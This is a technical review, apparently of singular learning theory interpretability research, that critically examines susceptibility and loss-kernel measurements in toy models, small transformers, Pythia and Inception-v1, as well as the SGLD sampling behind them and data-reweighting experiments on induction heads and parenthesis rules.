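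- In a mixture of two bell curves centred at μ and −μ, f is |μ|.
- In a regression whose coefficient matrix is a product UVᵀ of limited rank, f is the second-largest singular value of that matrix.
- In a network with ten hidden neurons, f is the effective number of neurons, (Σ s_j)²/Σ s_j², where s_j is the size of neuron j's incoming weight times the size of its outgoing weight.

As β increases, the second singular value shrinks towards zero and the effective number of neurons falls. In all three models, β Var(f) peaks at an intermediate β. Plummer interprets these peaks as signs that the posterior is reorganising, as a magnet does at its critical temperature.

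But such a peak also appears where nothing reorganises. Take a single weight w with a standard Gaussian prior and log-likelihood −cw²/2. The posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(1 + βc) at every β, and it only gets narrower. For f = w²,

β Var(w²) = 2β/(1 + βc)²,

which has a peak at β = 1/c. The peak marks the temperature at which the data begin to outweigh the prior. A genuine transition should also become sharper in larger systems, so measuring the peak at several network sizes would help to distinguish the two cases.

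The choice of observables also matters. In the mixture, μ and −μ describe the same distribution, so |μ| can show whether the two curves have separated but not whether the posterior has concentrated on one sign. The effective number of neurons breaks Plummer's own rule that an observable should depend only on the predictions. It is 1 for the network from the first section that computes f(x) = x with a single neuron, and 2 for the network that computes the same function split equally between two neurons.

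### Transformers trained on simulated physics

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* studies networks that learn by ordinary training on data whose rules are known. The first is a transformer with about 15 million weights that models 16 × 16 grids by predicting one site at a time, starting from the bottom. All the grids percolate, meaning that a connected path of occupied sites joins the bottom row to the top. The occupation probability h varies between 0.35 and 0.6.

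The susceptibility of the loss to h is negative below about 0.475, the middle of the range, and positive above it. It shrinks towards zero during training. The study's interpretation is that the network first fits typical grids and then the whole range. The susceptibility has little to do with percolation, since most sites could be occupied or empty without affecting whether the grid percolates.

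To isolate percolation, the study counts only the loss at critical sites, which must be occupied for the grid to percolate, given the part the network has already received. This restricted susceptibility is positive throughout and largest for small h. The study concludes that sparser grids should make percolation easier to learn, and tests this by retraining the network on data weighted towards small or large h. Each retrained network received the lower half of a grid and completed the upper half. The networks trained on sparser grids learned to produce tall connected clusters sooner.

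The prediction was correct, but a simpler measurement might have given it as well. In a sparse grid fewer paths lead upwards, so more sites should be critical, and a network that sees more critical sites has more chances to learn about them. Counting critical sites at each h would test this explanation. The study compared the susceptibility with three other quantities instead:

- The loss did not rise or fall consistently with h.
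- The size of the loss gradient was too noisy to give a stable order.
- The dot product of that gradient with the gradient of the loss at critical sites ordered the values of h consistently, but it changed sign twice while the network was learning percolation.

The second network, with about 433,000 weights, predicts the motion of 64 particles that fall and collide in a box. These data have no natural parameter to vary, so the study introduces one, h, by weighting each state x by exp(hψ(x)), where ψ is the total collision force. Early in training, the susceptibility of the attention heads to h is positive, meaning more collisions would raise their average loss. It turns negative just as the network's error on colliding particles drops. The whole network's susceptibility stays flat.

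Averaging over only one part of the network revealed a change that the full average did not show. Attention had to matter in this architecture, because only attention heads carry information between particles. Repeating the measurement on the other layers would show whether the change of sign is specific to attention.

### Sampling around a trained network

All of these covariances are averages over a distribution that nobody can sample exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the trained weights w\* and repeats the step

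w → w − (ε/2)[t∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + √ε × (standard Gaussian noise),

where ε is the step size, t = nβ, and L_m is the loss on a small random batch of m examples. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the term with γ pulls them back towards w\*, and the noise keeps them moving. To study one component, the sampler updates only that component's weights and holds the rest at their trained values.

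Estimating a component's susceptibility requires two such runs. The restricted run gives the average of the product in the covariance and the component's average excess loss. The average loss on the example, relative to the overall loss, must come from a run in which all weights move.

For a quadratic loss one can calculate how well SGLD works, ignoring the noise from the batches. Along a direction with curvature h_i, let a = ε(th_i + γ)/2. The variance of the samples settles at

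1/((th_i + γ)(1 − a/2)),

compared with the correct value 1/(th_i + γ). It is too large by a factor that grows with the step size, and the sampler diverges if a exceeds 2. The sampler also needs roughly 1/a steps to forget where it started. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and the flattest determines how long the run must be.

RMSProp preconditioning helps by giving each weight its own step size, which is larger where recent gradients have been small. The physical-data study uses this method. For percolation, it sets ε = 10⁻⁷ and γ = 0.5, with a stability constant of 0.001 that limits any increase in step size to a factor of 1,000. Even at that limit, sampling along a completely flat direction would take about 40,000 steps to lose its dependence on the starting point. Each run has 10,240 steps, and the estimate uses only the last 512. During those 512 steps, the variance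 along such a direction would be less than half a percent of its correct value of 2.

The measured covariances therefore mostly reflect the steeper directions, even where the formulas give the flat ones the most weight. The study plots the loss at each step and rejects settings where it spikes, drifts or differs between runs. These plots cannot reveal this problem, because moving along a flat direction does not change the loss. The study says it did not systematically test how its results depend on the sampler's settings. A simple first check would be to repeat the measurement with a run ten times as long.

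### A benchmark with known learning coefficients

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the standard convergence proofs for SGLD do not apply to networks with flat directions. Those proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum, typically linear growth. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly.

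Sampling can diverge on the loss w⁴. Without noise or localisation, one step multiplies w by 1 − 2εtw². If εt = 0.01 and |w| > 10, each step flips the sign of w and increases its magnitude. For large t, the noise would almost never carry w that far in a run of realistic length. That may be why sampling near w\* often works even though the global proofs fail, but Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the explanation as an open problem.

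They instead tested five samplers on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula and later work give the exact learning coefficient λ. Each sampler estimates λ as t times the average increase in loss above its starting value. The networks had up to about 100 million weights in tests at special solutions, where λ is as small as possible. In tests at typical solutions, they had at most about 10,000 weights because λ is harder to compute there.

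Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Plain SGLD also consistently underestimated λ at the special solutions, although it was accurate at typical ones. RMSProp preconditioning and a similar method based on the Adam optimiser were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks by λ more reliably, but both overestimated λ at typical solutions.

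Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum of d/2 by orders of magnitude. In a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values with no warning.

Too large a step size raises the estimate of λ and too short a run lowers it, so a step size may give the right value only because the two errors cancel. Someone who knows λ can find that step size, but in a real network λ is unknown. Even a perfect sampler would give too low a value at realistic t if the multiplicity m is greater than 1, as for K = a²b².

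The benchmark also tests only the average loss. A sampler can get this average right and still get covariances wrong, because a flat direction adds nothing to the average loss but can add a lot to the covariance of two other observables. Linear networks could provide a stricter test, because for some of them one can calculate covariances such as the matrix O₁ from Gerraty and Murfet's expansion and compare them with the sampler's output.

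### From a finite data set to the data distribution

A susceptibility is defined using the loss over the whole data distribution, but even a perfect sampler would use the posterior for the n available examples. Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* that the estimate from n examples is consistent and asymptotically unbiased, meaning that both the estimate and its average over data sets approach the true susceptibility as n grows. The proof covers singular models and component observables, and requires nβ to go to infinity while β goes to zero, as with β = 1/log n.

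An ordinary minimum shows why β should go to zero. With n examples, the lowest point of the measured loss is typically about 1/√n away from w\*, in units where the curvature is 1. The posterior's width is 1/√(nβ). This distance is as large as the width at β = 1, but much smaller than the width when β is small.

Training in the percolation study used about 17 million grids, so nβ = 50 corresponds to a β of only about 0.000003. An nβ of 50 is not large for a network with 15 million weights, so it is doubtful whether the limit describes this measurement.

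The primer by Elliott and Murfet summarises the theorem as a statement that the difference between the estimate and the true susceptibility tends to zero. Stated this way, the guarantee is weak, because at an ordinary minimum the susceptibility of a smooth observable itself shrinks at least as fast as 1/(nβ), so an estimator that always returned zero would also satisfy it. Experimenters need the error to be small relative to the susceptibility.

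At any n and β, the estimate multiplied by β is also exactly the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes when one training example gains weight at the expense of all the others equally. The theorem is therefore unnecessary for finding how the posterior for this particular data set would respond, although the sampler must still explore that posterior properly.

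## Measurements in language and vision models

In a language model, an example z is a token (a word or piece of a word) together with the text before it. The loss ℓ_z is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that token based on the preceding text. Nobody has a full description of how language or vision models work, so researchers check the covariances they measure against partial knowledge, such as a mechanism found in earlier work or a human classification of images.

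### Induction heads in a small transformer

*Structural Inference* measures susceptibilities in a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads. The training text came from the Pile, a public collection that includes code, patents, e-mails and scientific papers. Some of the same researchers had previously established what several of the heads do.

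The best-understood structure in this model is the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the" again, the circuit raises the probability of "cat". Heads in the first layer record the token before each position. Induction heads in the second layer use this record to find what followed "the" last time.

The experiment took 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen text collections and estimated every head's susceptibility to each token. It then standardized each head's values to mean 0 and variance 1, and applied principal component analysis to each layer. This analysis finds the pattern across heads that accounts for as much of the variance as possible, then the pattern at right angles to it that accounts for as much of the rest as possible, and so on.

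The first component, in which all heads have about the same loading, accounts for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. Word endings, repeated patterns and closing brackets have positive values, while word starts and spaces have negative ones. *Structural Inference* takes this as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words.

There is a simpler explanation, which does not involve the heads. For a quadratic loss, the weights outside a component dominate its susceptibilities and make all components look alike, as calculated earlier. The same thing can happen in the estimator used here. Let E_C be the average excess loss when only head C varies. Let A_z be the average of ℓ_z − L when all weights vary, and A_Cz the same average when only C varies. The estimate is

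−Cov_C[L, ℓ_z − L] + E_C (A_z − A_Cz),

where Cov_C is the covariance with only C varying. A_z is the same for every head, and one head is a small part of the network, so A_Cz should stay close to its value at the trained weights. Rescaling then removes most of the difference in E_C between heads. What remains is a shared pattern that measures how much the prediction of a token suffers when all the weights are disturbed. Word endings and repeated patterns have the most to lose, because the model predicts them well from context. Word starts are hard to predict anyway. One could test this explanation by comparing the first component with A_z, which the sampler already provides.

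The shared pattern also makes the signs hard to interpret, and only differences between heads seem informative. In patent texts, one of the two induction heads has higher values on repeated patterns than on other tokens. Under the sign convention of *Structural Inference*, this would mean that the head suppresses the patterns it copies.

The second component contains such differences. It has positive loadings on five heads (the two induction heads, the two heads that record the previous token, and one that attends to the current token) and negative loadings on the other eleven. On the data side, it contrasts word endings with repeated patterns. The same division appeared in all four networks trained from different random starts.

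This component accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. Without the shared pattern, it accounts for 39% and 45% of the remaining variance, compared with 14% each for seven equal components. The result is also unlikely to be due to chance, because there are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, and a random division would be right in both layers about once in 16,000 attempts. Counting the current-token head as a success is slightly generous, since the standard description of an induction circuit does not include it.

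A third component is harder to interpret. Its positive loadings include three heads that earlier work linked to matching brackets, and its negative values often fall on closing brackets, but other heads and tokens also contribute.

### Loss size, ablation and token frequency

*Structural Inference* finds very little correlation between susceptibilities and either the loss on a token or the effect of ablation, meaning the change in a token's loss when a head's output is set to zero. The detailed ablation comparison covers two heads on two text collections. These checks show that susceptibilities are not redundant with the other two measurements, but not that they are better. To test that, one would apply the same principal component analysis to the ablation effects and see whether the induction heads separate there as well.

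Token frequency matters more, at least for susceptibilities to whole text collections. One head in the first layer has an unusually negative susceptibility to code from GitHub, largely because code contains so many spaces. About 43,000 of the 163,000 tokens in the GitHub sample are spaces, compared with 16,000 in posts from Hacker News. The head's average susceptibility to a space is −1.89, so spaces contribute about 40% of its negative total. If the GitHub sample had as few spaces as Hacker News and nothing else changed, the head's net susceptibility would shrink by roughly three quarters.

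Susceptibilities depend on a token's context as well as its identity. In scientific papers, one head's susceptibilities to the token "to" form two separate groups, positive when "to" is an ordinary English word and negative when it is part of the LaTeX command for an arrow. Another head's susceptibilities differ between the slash in a web address and the slash in "either/or".

### The same measurements during training

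Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the same transformer through its 50,000 training steps. They gave each token in context a vector of 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and plotted the vectors in a low-dimensional map with UMAP. UMAP is designed to keep near neighbours together, but distances between far-apart groups have little meaning. Wang and colleagues also averaged the susceptibilities over each type of token, which avoids this problem.

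At step 900, the map is long and thin because the shared pattern accounts for 98.8% of the variance. Different types of tokens are mixed together. By the end of training, this share has fallen to 95.2%, and word endings, repeated patterns, numbers and spaces occupy different regions. The text is the same at both steps, so the separation cannot come from the data alone.

The averages for repeated patterns start to rise slowly around step 2,000 and rise quickly shortly before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variance among these tokens grows from 2.3% to 6.4%. This timing in the susceptibilities is similar to what two independent measurements of the same network had shown. The connection between the previous-token heads and the induction heads strengthens gradually from about step 2,000 and faster after about step 8,500. The attention pattern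 typical of induction heads develops mostly between steps 9,000 and 17,500.

The heads divide cleanly only when Wang and colleagues analyse each layer separately. When they combine the layers, the second component mostly contrasts the first layer with the second, and the heads of the induction circuit stand out only by having the largest or smallest loadings within their layer.

The map also showed a structure that nobody had been looking for. By step 9,000, some spaces have split off into their own group, which by the end forms a "fin" on the side of the map. The group consists of spaces that follow other spaces, and those further out tend to have more spaces before them, in some cases hundreds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has developed a way to distinguish and count spaces, although they do not explain how it works.

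A smooth dependence on the number of spaces does not require counting. If a head spreads its attention over the preceding text, a longer run of spaces takes up a larger share of that attention, which changes the prediction gradually. One could test for counting by checking whether the model's predictions change at the right number of spaces, for instance where a line of code should stop being indented. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, often makes single spaces into separate tokens, so this model receives far more space tokens than most language models do.

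### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million weights. They took 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, and computed susceptibilities for 32 components of the model. They expected tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons to have similar susceptibilities.

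The paper makes "similar reasons" precise by starting from the table of probabilities q(y|x) that token y follows context x. A singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum of patterns, called modes, each of which pairs a set of contexts with a set of continuations. In the paper's toy example, a full stop can come before a capitalised word or a new line. One type of context always leads to the capital, another always to the new line, and a third to either. If the third type leads to both equally often, the first mode adds the two continuations together. The second mode contrasts them, with opposite signs for the first two types of context and zero for the third.

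Because a covariance is linear in the loss, the susceptibility of a component to the pair (x, y) splits into

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − constant.

The coefficients s_αβ depend only on the data and measure how strongly each pair of modes α and β accounts for y following x. The responses χ_αβ depend on the network and are the same for every example.

Gordon and colleagues argue that two examples with similar reasons have nearly equal coefficients and hence nearly equal susceptibilities. This argument works only if the examples agree on the strongest modes and the network barely responds to the weaker modes that distinguish them. The full sets of coefficients are never close, because they are the coordinates, in an orthonormal basis, of vectors that are orthogonal for any two different examples. A cluster therefore depends on which modes the network barely responds to, as well as on the data.

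Before clustering, Gordon and colleagues standardised the matrix as Elliott and Murfet describe, which removes most of the shared pattern. They then connected every example to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer examples. They measured the quality of a cluster by its conductance, which is the total strength of links leaving the cluster divided by the total strength of all its members' links. A value near 0 means the cluster is well separated, and randomly chosen groups have values near 1.

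The algorithm finds a cluster as follows:

1. Pick a random example that the algorithm has not yet dealt with.
2. Follow a random walk along the links that returns to the starting example with probability 0.001 at each step, and rank the examples by how often the walk visits them.
3. Cut the ranking at the point where the examples above it have the lowest conductance.
4. Discard the group if it has fewer than 20 members or includes over 99% of the ranked examples. Otherwise record it as a cluster.

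This process repeats until fewer than 0.1% of the examples remain. It produced 510 clusters with an average of 976 members. If the clusters do not overlap, they contain about 64% of the examples.

Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. The asterisk falls into one set of clusters when it means multiplication and another when it marks italics, and opening and closing quotation marks fall into separate clusters. Other clusters combine different tokens that have the same role, such as the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign. Web pages produce separate clusters for the opening bracket of a tag, the tag's name, its attributes and the closing tag.

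The 510 clusters do not correspond one-to-one with distinct things the model has learned. Three of them are for the article "an", for example, and at least three are for "and" in lists. The total also depends on the chosen number of neighbours and minimum size.

### Matches with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set of candidates. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to name it. Since autoencoders use activations and susceptibilities use changes in the weights, agreement between them would be evidence that both detect something real.

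No trained autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used autoencoders for the larger Pythia-70M. They searched three middle layers with 32,768 features each, testing features on up to 30 examples from a cluster. A feature counted as active on an example if its activation on the target token was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of its activations in a window of about 60 surrounding tokens. It matched the cluster if it was active on at least 80% of the examples.

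By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) have a match. Coincidence cannot explain this, because a feature active on a random tenth of tokens would have less than a one in a million billion chance of reaching 24 out of 30. To check that the features were specific, Gordon and colleagues also tested each one on examples from 20 other clusters, and almost all were active less than 5% of the time.

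A feature can still match a cluster without detecting its specific pattern. If every member of a cluster is the word "the", any feature that detects "the" will match it, regardless of what else the members have in common. This seems to happen in practice, because a single feature matches separate clusters for "the" after "that", after "to" and at the start of a line. Some features also match unrelated clusters. One matches both the word "lot" in "a lot" and the double space between multiple-choice answers. The 5% limit does not rule this out, because a feature could match about 30 of the 510 clusters and stay within it. Comparing each cluster with a random sample of the same tokens from other contexts would show how many matches depend on the cluster's pattern.

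Half of the clusters have no match, which could have several causes. Pythia-70M is a different model, and it may represent some patterns in layers that the search did not include. The matching rule also requires one feature to cover a whole cluster. Clusters for single words often have a match, while clusters that combine several prepositions or several kinds of closing bracket often do not, perhaps because the autoencoder uses a separate feature for each token. Allowing small sets of features to match would test this. Some unmatched clusters may also be accidents of the clustering, or real structure that autoencoders miss. The match rate alone cannot distinguish these cases.

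The agreement is much smaller in the other direction, with at most 259 of the 98,304 features searched (0.3%) corresponding to a cluster. Part of the gap comes from the amount of data. Gordon and colleagues mention that one well-known set of autoencoders was trained on 8 billion data points, about 10,000 times as many as they used.

### Whether the clusters come from the model

In many of the 510 clusters, a few tokens dominate. The average entropy of the tokens in a cluster is 1.23, equivalent to two or three equally common tokens. Token identity therefore accounts for much of the clustering, but not all of it, since different uses of the asterisk and the quotation mark fall into separate clusters.

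Similarity in the data is harder to rule out. Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the same examples in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion weights, and found that the clusters from the smallest model still had conductance well below 1. They take this as evidence that the clusters are genuine patterns that the larger models also respond to. But all the models learned from the same text, and any reasonable measure of similarity would probably keep the exponents of polynomials together. Random groups are too easy a comparison, and a better one would be groups of examples that share their last two or three tokens, which require no model to form.

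The strongest control sets nβ = 0, which replaces the posterior with Gaussian noise around the trained weights, regardless of the shape of the loss. This gave 288 clusters instead of 510, with an average of 567 members, so they covered at most 21% of the examples. The shared pattern accounted for 87% of the variance instead of 71%. The control no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks, or opening from closing web page tags.

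So the loss affects what the method finds, but it is less clear that the geometry of the loss is responsible. When the loss does not constrain the weights, they also move further in steep directions, which damages the model more. The two runs therefore differ in the amount of damage as well as in the shape of the noise. Reducing the Gaussian noise until it raised the average loss by the same amount as in the other run would separate the two effects. Even plain noise yields 288 clusters, which suggests that a good part of the structure does not depend on fine details of the loss.

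Naming the clusters involves human judgement. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. They checked 30 examples from each of 12 clusters. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the examples fitted the label, and only one cluster was below 75%. However, the researchers had picked some of the 12 as good illustrations, and a broad label such as "prepositions" is easy to satisfy. In a stricter test, someone who had seen only the label would have to distinguish members of the cluster from other uses of the same tokens.

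### The loss kernel on two arithmetic tasks

The loss kernel of Adam and colleagues is the covariance between the losses on two inputs. They first tested it on two tasks that should have separate mechanisms and whose losses should therefore have zero covariance.

One experiment used a two-layer transformer trained to add and divide modulo 97 until it made no errors on the training data. The researchers sampled 24,000 weight settings near the trained network and compared 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Covariances between an addition and a division were narrowly distributed around zero, while covariances within a task were much larger. A UMAP plot showed one cluster for each task and a small third one for divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero.

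The result agrees with the theory, but the experiment's design made it likely. Each task had its own set of input tokens, so the weights that encode the numbers were separate from the start. Low covariance between tasks could come from these weights even if the rest of the network were shared. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the network's mechanisms for the two tasks are separate. Giving both tasks the same number tokens, with one extra token to indicate the operation, would test the theory more strictly.

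### Inception-v1 and the WordNet hierarchy

The second experiment used Inception-v1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes from the ImageNet collection. These classes are part of WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy in which terriers are dogs, dogs are mammals and mammals are animals. The network learned only the class labels, not the hierarchy.

Adam and colleagues computed the correlations between the losses on 10,000 images that were not used for training. An image's closest neighbours often shared its texture, shape, colour or content. On the map, animals separated from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and dogs, birds and insects formed separate regions. An image's 30 nearest neighbours shared a WordNet category with it more often than expected by chance, and the increase over chance was greatest at intermediate levels of the hierarchy.

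Raw similarity between photographs cannot explain this alone, because the same images showed no coherent structure before training. A rough division between animals and things appeared after 710 training steps, and a cluster of dogs appeared after 1,388. Finer groups came later.

The output layer is a more serious concern. Adam and colleagues found that images with the same label tend to have correlated losses for a trivial reason. After only ten sampling steps on an untrained network, they could recover every label perfectly. A short calculation explains why. Let e_z be the vector of predicted class probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), and a_z the activations that enter the output layer. If only the output weights vary, with independent noise of variance σ², the covariance of two losses is

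σ² (e_z · e_z′)(a_z · a_z′)

to leading order. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 1/1,000. The product e_z · e_z′ is then about 1 for two images with the same label and −0.001 for two with different labels, whatever the pictures look like.

To avoid this, Adam and colleagues do not count images with the same label as neighbours, but that may not be enough in a trained network. Suppose the network is given photographs of two different breeds of dog, and for each it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct breed and 0.4 to the same third breed. The vectors e_z and e_z′ then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the losses are correlated through the output layer alone. Since networks tend to confuse classes that are close in WordNet, part of the hierarchy could come from these confusions, which are visible in the network's predictions without any sampling. Keeping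 the output weights fixed during sampling would show how much structure comes from earlier layers.

In another experiment, Adam and colleagues gave wrong labels to 1,000 training images and trained the network to convergence. The variance of the loss averaged 2.14 on the mislabelled images and 1.11 on the others. A random mislabelled image had a larger variance than a random normal one 95.8% of the time. The network has to memorise mislabelled images individually, which presumably restricts how far the weights can move. A comparison with the ordinary training loss would be useful, since mislabelled images often have a high loss.

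The Bayesian influence functions of Kreer and colleagues use the same covariance but can be tested more directly. They predict the effect of giving a training example more weight, which one can check by retraining the model. Similarity between arbitrary images has no such direct check, and WordNet is only a partial substitute.

### Sampler settings

The loss kernel depends on γ, the parameter that keeps the weights close to the trained network. At γ = 100, neighbouring images tend to match in colour, while at γ = 1,300 colour matters much less and the WordNet categories are much clearer. The kernel hardly changes between 900 and 1,500. With a small γ, the weights move further, especially in flat directions, and the estimates take longer to settle. The colour effect could therefore come from the flatter directions or from unfinished sampling. Either way, agreement with WordNet is weaker evidence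 if γ was chosen to produce it.

For the main experiments, the table gives the curvature γ/(nβ) in the units of each network's weights. Where the loss has a curvature below this value, γ rather than the loss limits the weights.

| Network | Sampled weight settings per estimate | nβ | γ | γ/(nβ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-million-weight transformer | 400 | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| Pythia-14M | 400 | 3 | 300 | 100 |
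| Pythia-1.4B | 400 | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| Arithmetic transformer | 24,000 | 500 | 30,000 | 60 |
| Inception-v1 | 7,500 | 20 | 4,000 | 200 |

In Pythia-14M, the experimenters' choice of γ determines how far the weights move in every direction with curvature below 100. This may partly explain why plain noise reproduces some of the clusters.

The language model studies also use few samples. All tokens share the same 400 weight settings for a given head, so a chance fluctuation affects many tokens at once, and adding more tokens does not average it out. In one encouraging check, *Structural Inference* estimated the susceptibilities to whole text collections both directly and by averaging over tokens. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.96 and a slope of 9.8, compared with an expected 10. However, *Structural Inference* describes the effect of the sampler settings on susceptibilities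 as poorly understood.

### Cost and scale

Estimating susceptibilities takes a lot of computation because every component needs its own sampling run. Each run for Pythia-1.4B takes 64,000 steps, so 410 components take about 26 million. Gordon and colleagues used 40 H200 graphics processors for up to five days, or at most 4,800 processor-hours. *Structural Inference* reports a cost of about $5,000 for the 384 attention heads of the same model at one point in training, and about $2,000 for Pythia-410M. Following a model through training multiplies the cost by the number of checkpoints.

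The loss kernel takes much less compute, because one set of samples can be used for all pairs of inputs. Computing the ImageNet kernel took three hours on four A100 processors. Estimating a learning coefficient for a whole network also needs only one set of samples, and *Structural Inference* cites work that did this for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

The main obstacle to studying larger models may be the limits of the method rather than money. The number of clusters fell from 510 in Pythia-14M to 249 in Pythia-1.4B, and most clusters in the larger models had already appeared in the smallest. A model that predicts text better has presumably learned more patterns, so the method is probably missing the additional ones. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder with more weights, that distances become noisier with more components, and that responses to many patterns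 blur together. They propose decomposing the susceptibilities into sparse features, much as autoencoders do with activations, so that one example can belong to several patterns.

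## Changing the training data to test the measurements

By the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, a covariance measured in one trained network predicts how an average would respond to a change in the data, so one can test the prediction by changing the data and retraining. The percolation study did this with sparser and denser grids. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use the same relation in reverse, choosing a change in a network's internal structure and calculating which change in the data should produce it.

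### From a desired change to new training data

Let μ be the list of averages ⟨φ_j⟩, for instance one for each attention head, and let X be the susceptibility matrix, with a row for each observable and a column for each example. If the examples' shares of the data change by small amounts dq, the averages change by

dμ = nβ X dq.

The factor nβ cancels the 1/(nβ) in the definition of a susceptibility. To find dq for a desired dμ, one has to invert X. It usually has far more columns than rows, so many different changes in the data have the same effect, while some targets may be unreachable. The pseudo-inverse X† gives the change that comes closest to the target and, among equally good ones, has the smallest sum of squares:

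dq = (1/nβ) X† dμ = (1/nβ) Σ_k ((u_k · dμ)/σ_k) v_k.

Each mode k in the singular value decomposition of X pairs a pattern u_k across components with a pattern v_k across examples, and its singular value σ_k measures how strongly the two patterns are linked.

Suppose there are two heads and two kinds of example, and nβ = 1. The first head has susceptibilities 1 and 0.9 to the two kinds, and the second head has 0.9 and 1. The heads move together in a mode with σ = 1.9 and in opposite directions in a mode with σ = 0.1. Raising both averages by 0.01 requires increasing each kind's share of the data by 0.01/1.9, about half a percentage point, at the expense of all other data. Raising the first average and lowering the second by 0.01 requires increasing the first kind's share by 10 percentage points and reducing the second's by 10. This is impossible if the second kind makes up only 5% of the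 data.

Weak modes also magnify measurement errors. If sampling gives 0.95 instead of 0.9, the weaker singular value appears to be 0.05, and the calculated change in the data moves the heads apart twice as far as intended. If it gives 1.05, the heads move in the wrong directions. Elliott and Murfet point out that, in general, an error of δ in X causes one of order δ/σ² in the inverse. This matters for language models because the strongest mode is the pattern all heads share, and the differences between heads are in the weak modes.

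Ridge regularisation limits the damage from errors in X, but it also makes the heads move apart less than intended when X is correct. It replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + r), which never exceeds 1/(2√r). With r = 0.01, the factor for the strong mode hardly changes, but the factor for the weak mode falls from 10 to 5. The heads then move apart by half the intended amount if X is correct, and by 40% of it if the measured value is 0.95. If the measured value is 1.05, they still move the wrong way, but by 40% of the intended amount instead of 200%.

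In practice, one changes the training data by multiplying the loss on each example by a factor. A large change can make some factors negative, and training would then increase the loss on those examples. Wang and Murfet therefore take only the direction of the change from the theory and choose its size themselves.

### Strengthening and suppressing the induction circuit

The first experiment uses the 3-million-weight transformer from *Structural Inference*, in which the second principal component separates the induction circuit from the other heads. When the target is a single mode, dq is proportional to that mode's pattern across examples. Wang and Murfet projected each token's 16 susceptibilities onto the second component to get a score for that token. Tokens with strongly negative scores are mostly part of repeated patterns. In a biology abstract, for example, rare technical terms have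 such scores only from their second appearance onwards.

They then trained new networks with a weight on each token's loss. Tokens scoring above 0 had weight 1, tokens scoring below −2 had weight a, and the weight varied linearly between those scores. They trained four networks for each value of a, for about 20,000 steps. The last column of the table comes from one network for each value of a.

| Weight a | Induction heads | Second component's share of variance |
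| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% |

The effect was large and in the predicted direction, and the heads that record the previous token responded similarly. However, ordinary training gave the lowest loss on the original text, so stronger induction heads did not improve the language model overall.

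The experiment is a weaker test of the theory than it looks. Giving repeated patterns zero weight removes most of the reward for copying, so under almost any account of induction heads, they would fail to form. The scores also came from a network that already had the circuit. The weighting only partly follows the formula, which would also have reduced the weight of tokens with positive scores, such as word endings.

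Wang and Murfet also chose two changes to the training data by hand, without using susceptibilities. Replacing runs of spaces with single spaces broke up the "fin" of space tokens that Wang and colleagues had found in their map of the same model. Adding long runs of closing curly brackets produced a new fin, ordered by the number of preceding brackets. They drew the map with the new fin from the modified text, though, so part of the fin could come from the text itself. Mapping the original network on the same text would show how much.

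### Choosing between two rules

The second experiment tests generalisation more directly. Networks learn to judge whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are incorrectly nested. A network can classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing it on the omitted sequences shows which rule it uses, because only the counting rule accepts them.

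Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so by the free energy formula the posterior should favour the one with the smaller learning coefficient λ. Wang and Murfet measured how extra weight on each training example would change λ at each solution. To favour nesting, they set the weight of example z in proportion to

χ_z(counting) − χ_z(nesting).

They derive this from the pseudo-inverse by assuming that the two lists of susceptibilities are orthogonal and equally long, though equal length alone is enough to give this direction.

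Among 1,024 training examples, those with the largest differences included two recognisable types. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have numbers of opening and closing parentheses that differ by two, and the running count of closing parentheses is higher in at least half of the positions where the two running counts differ. Both rules reject both types, so adding them does not directly favour either rule. Wang and Murfet generated more sequences of each type, replaced other incorrect examples with them, and trained 100 networks on each data set.

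| Training data | Intended change in λ | Measured change in λ | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Higher for nesting | Higher for nesting, little change for counting | 0.004 |
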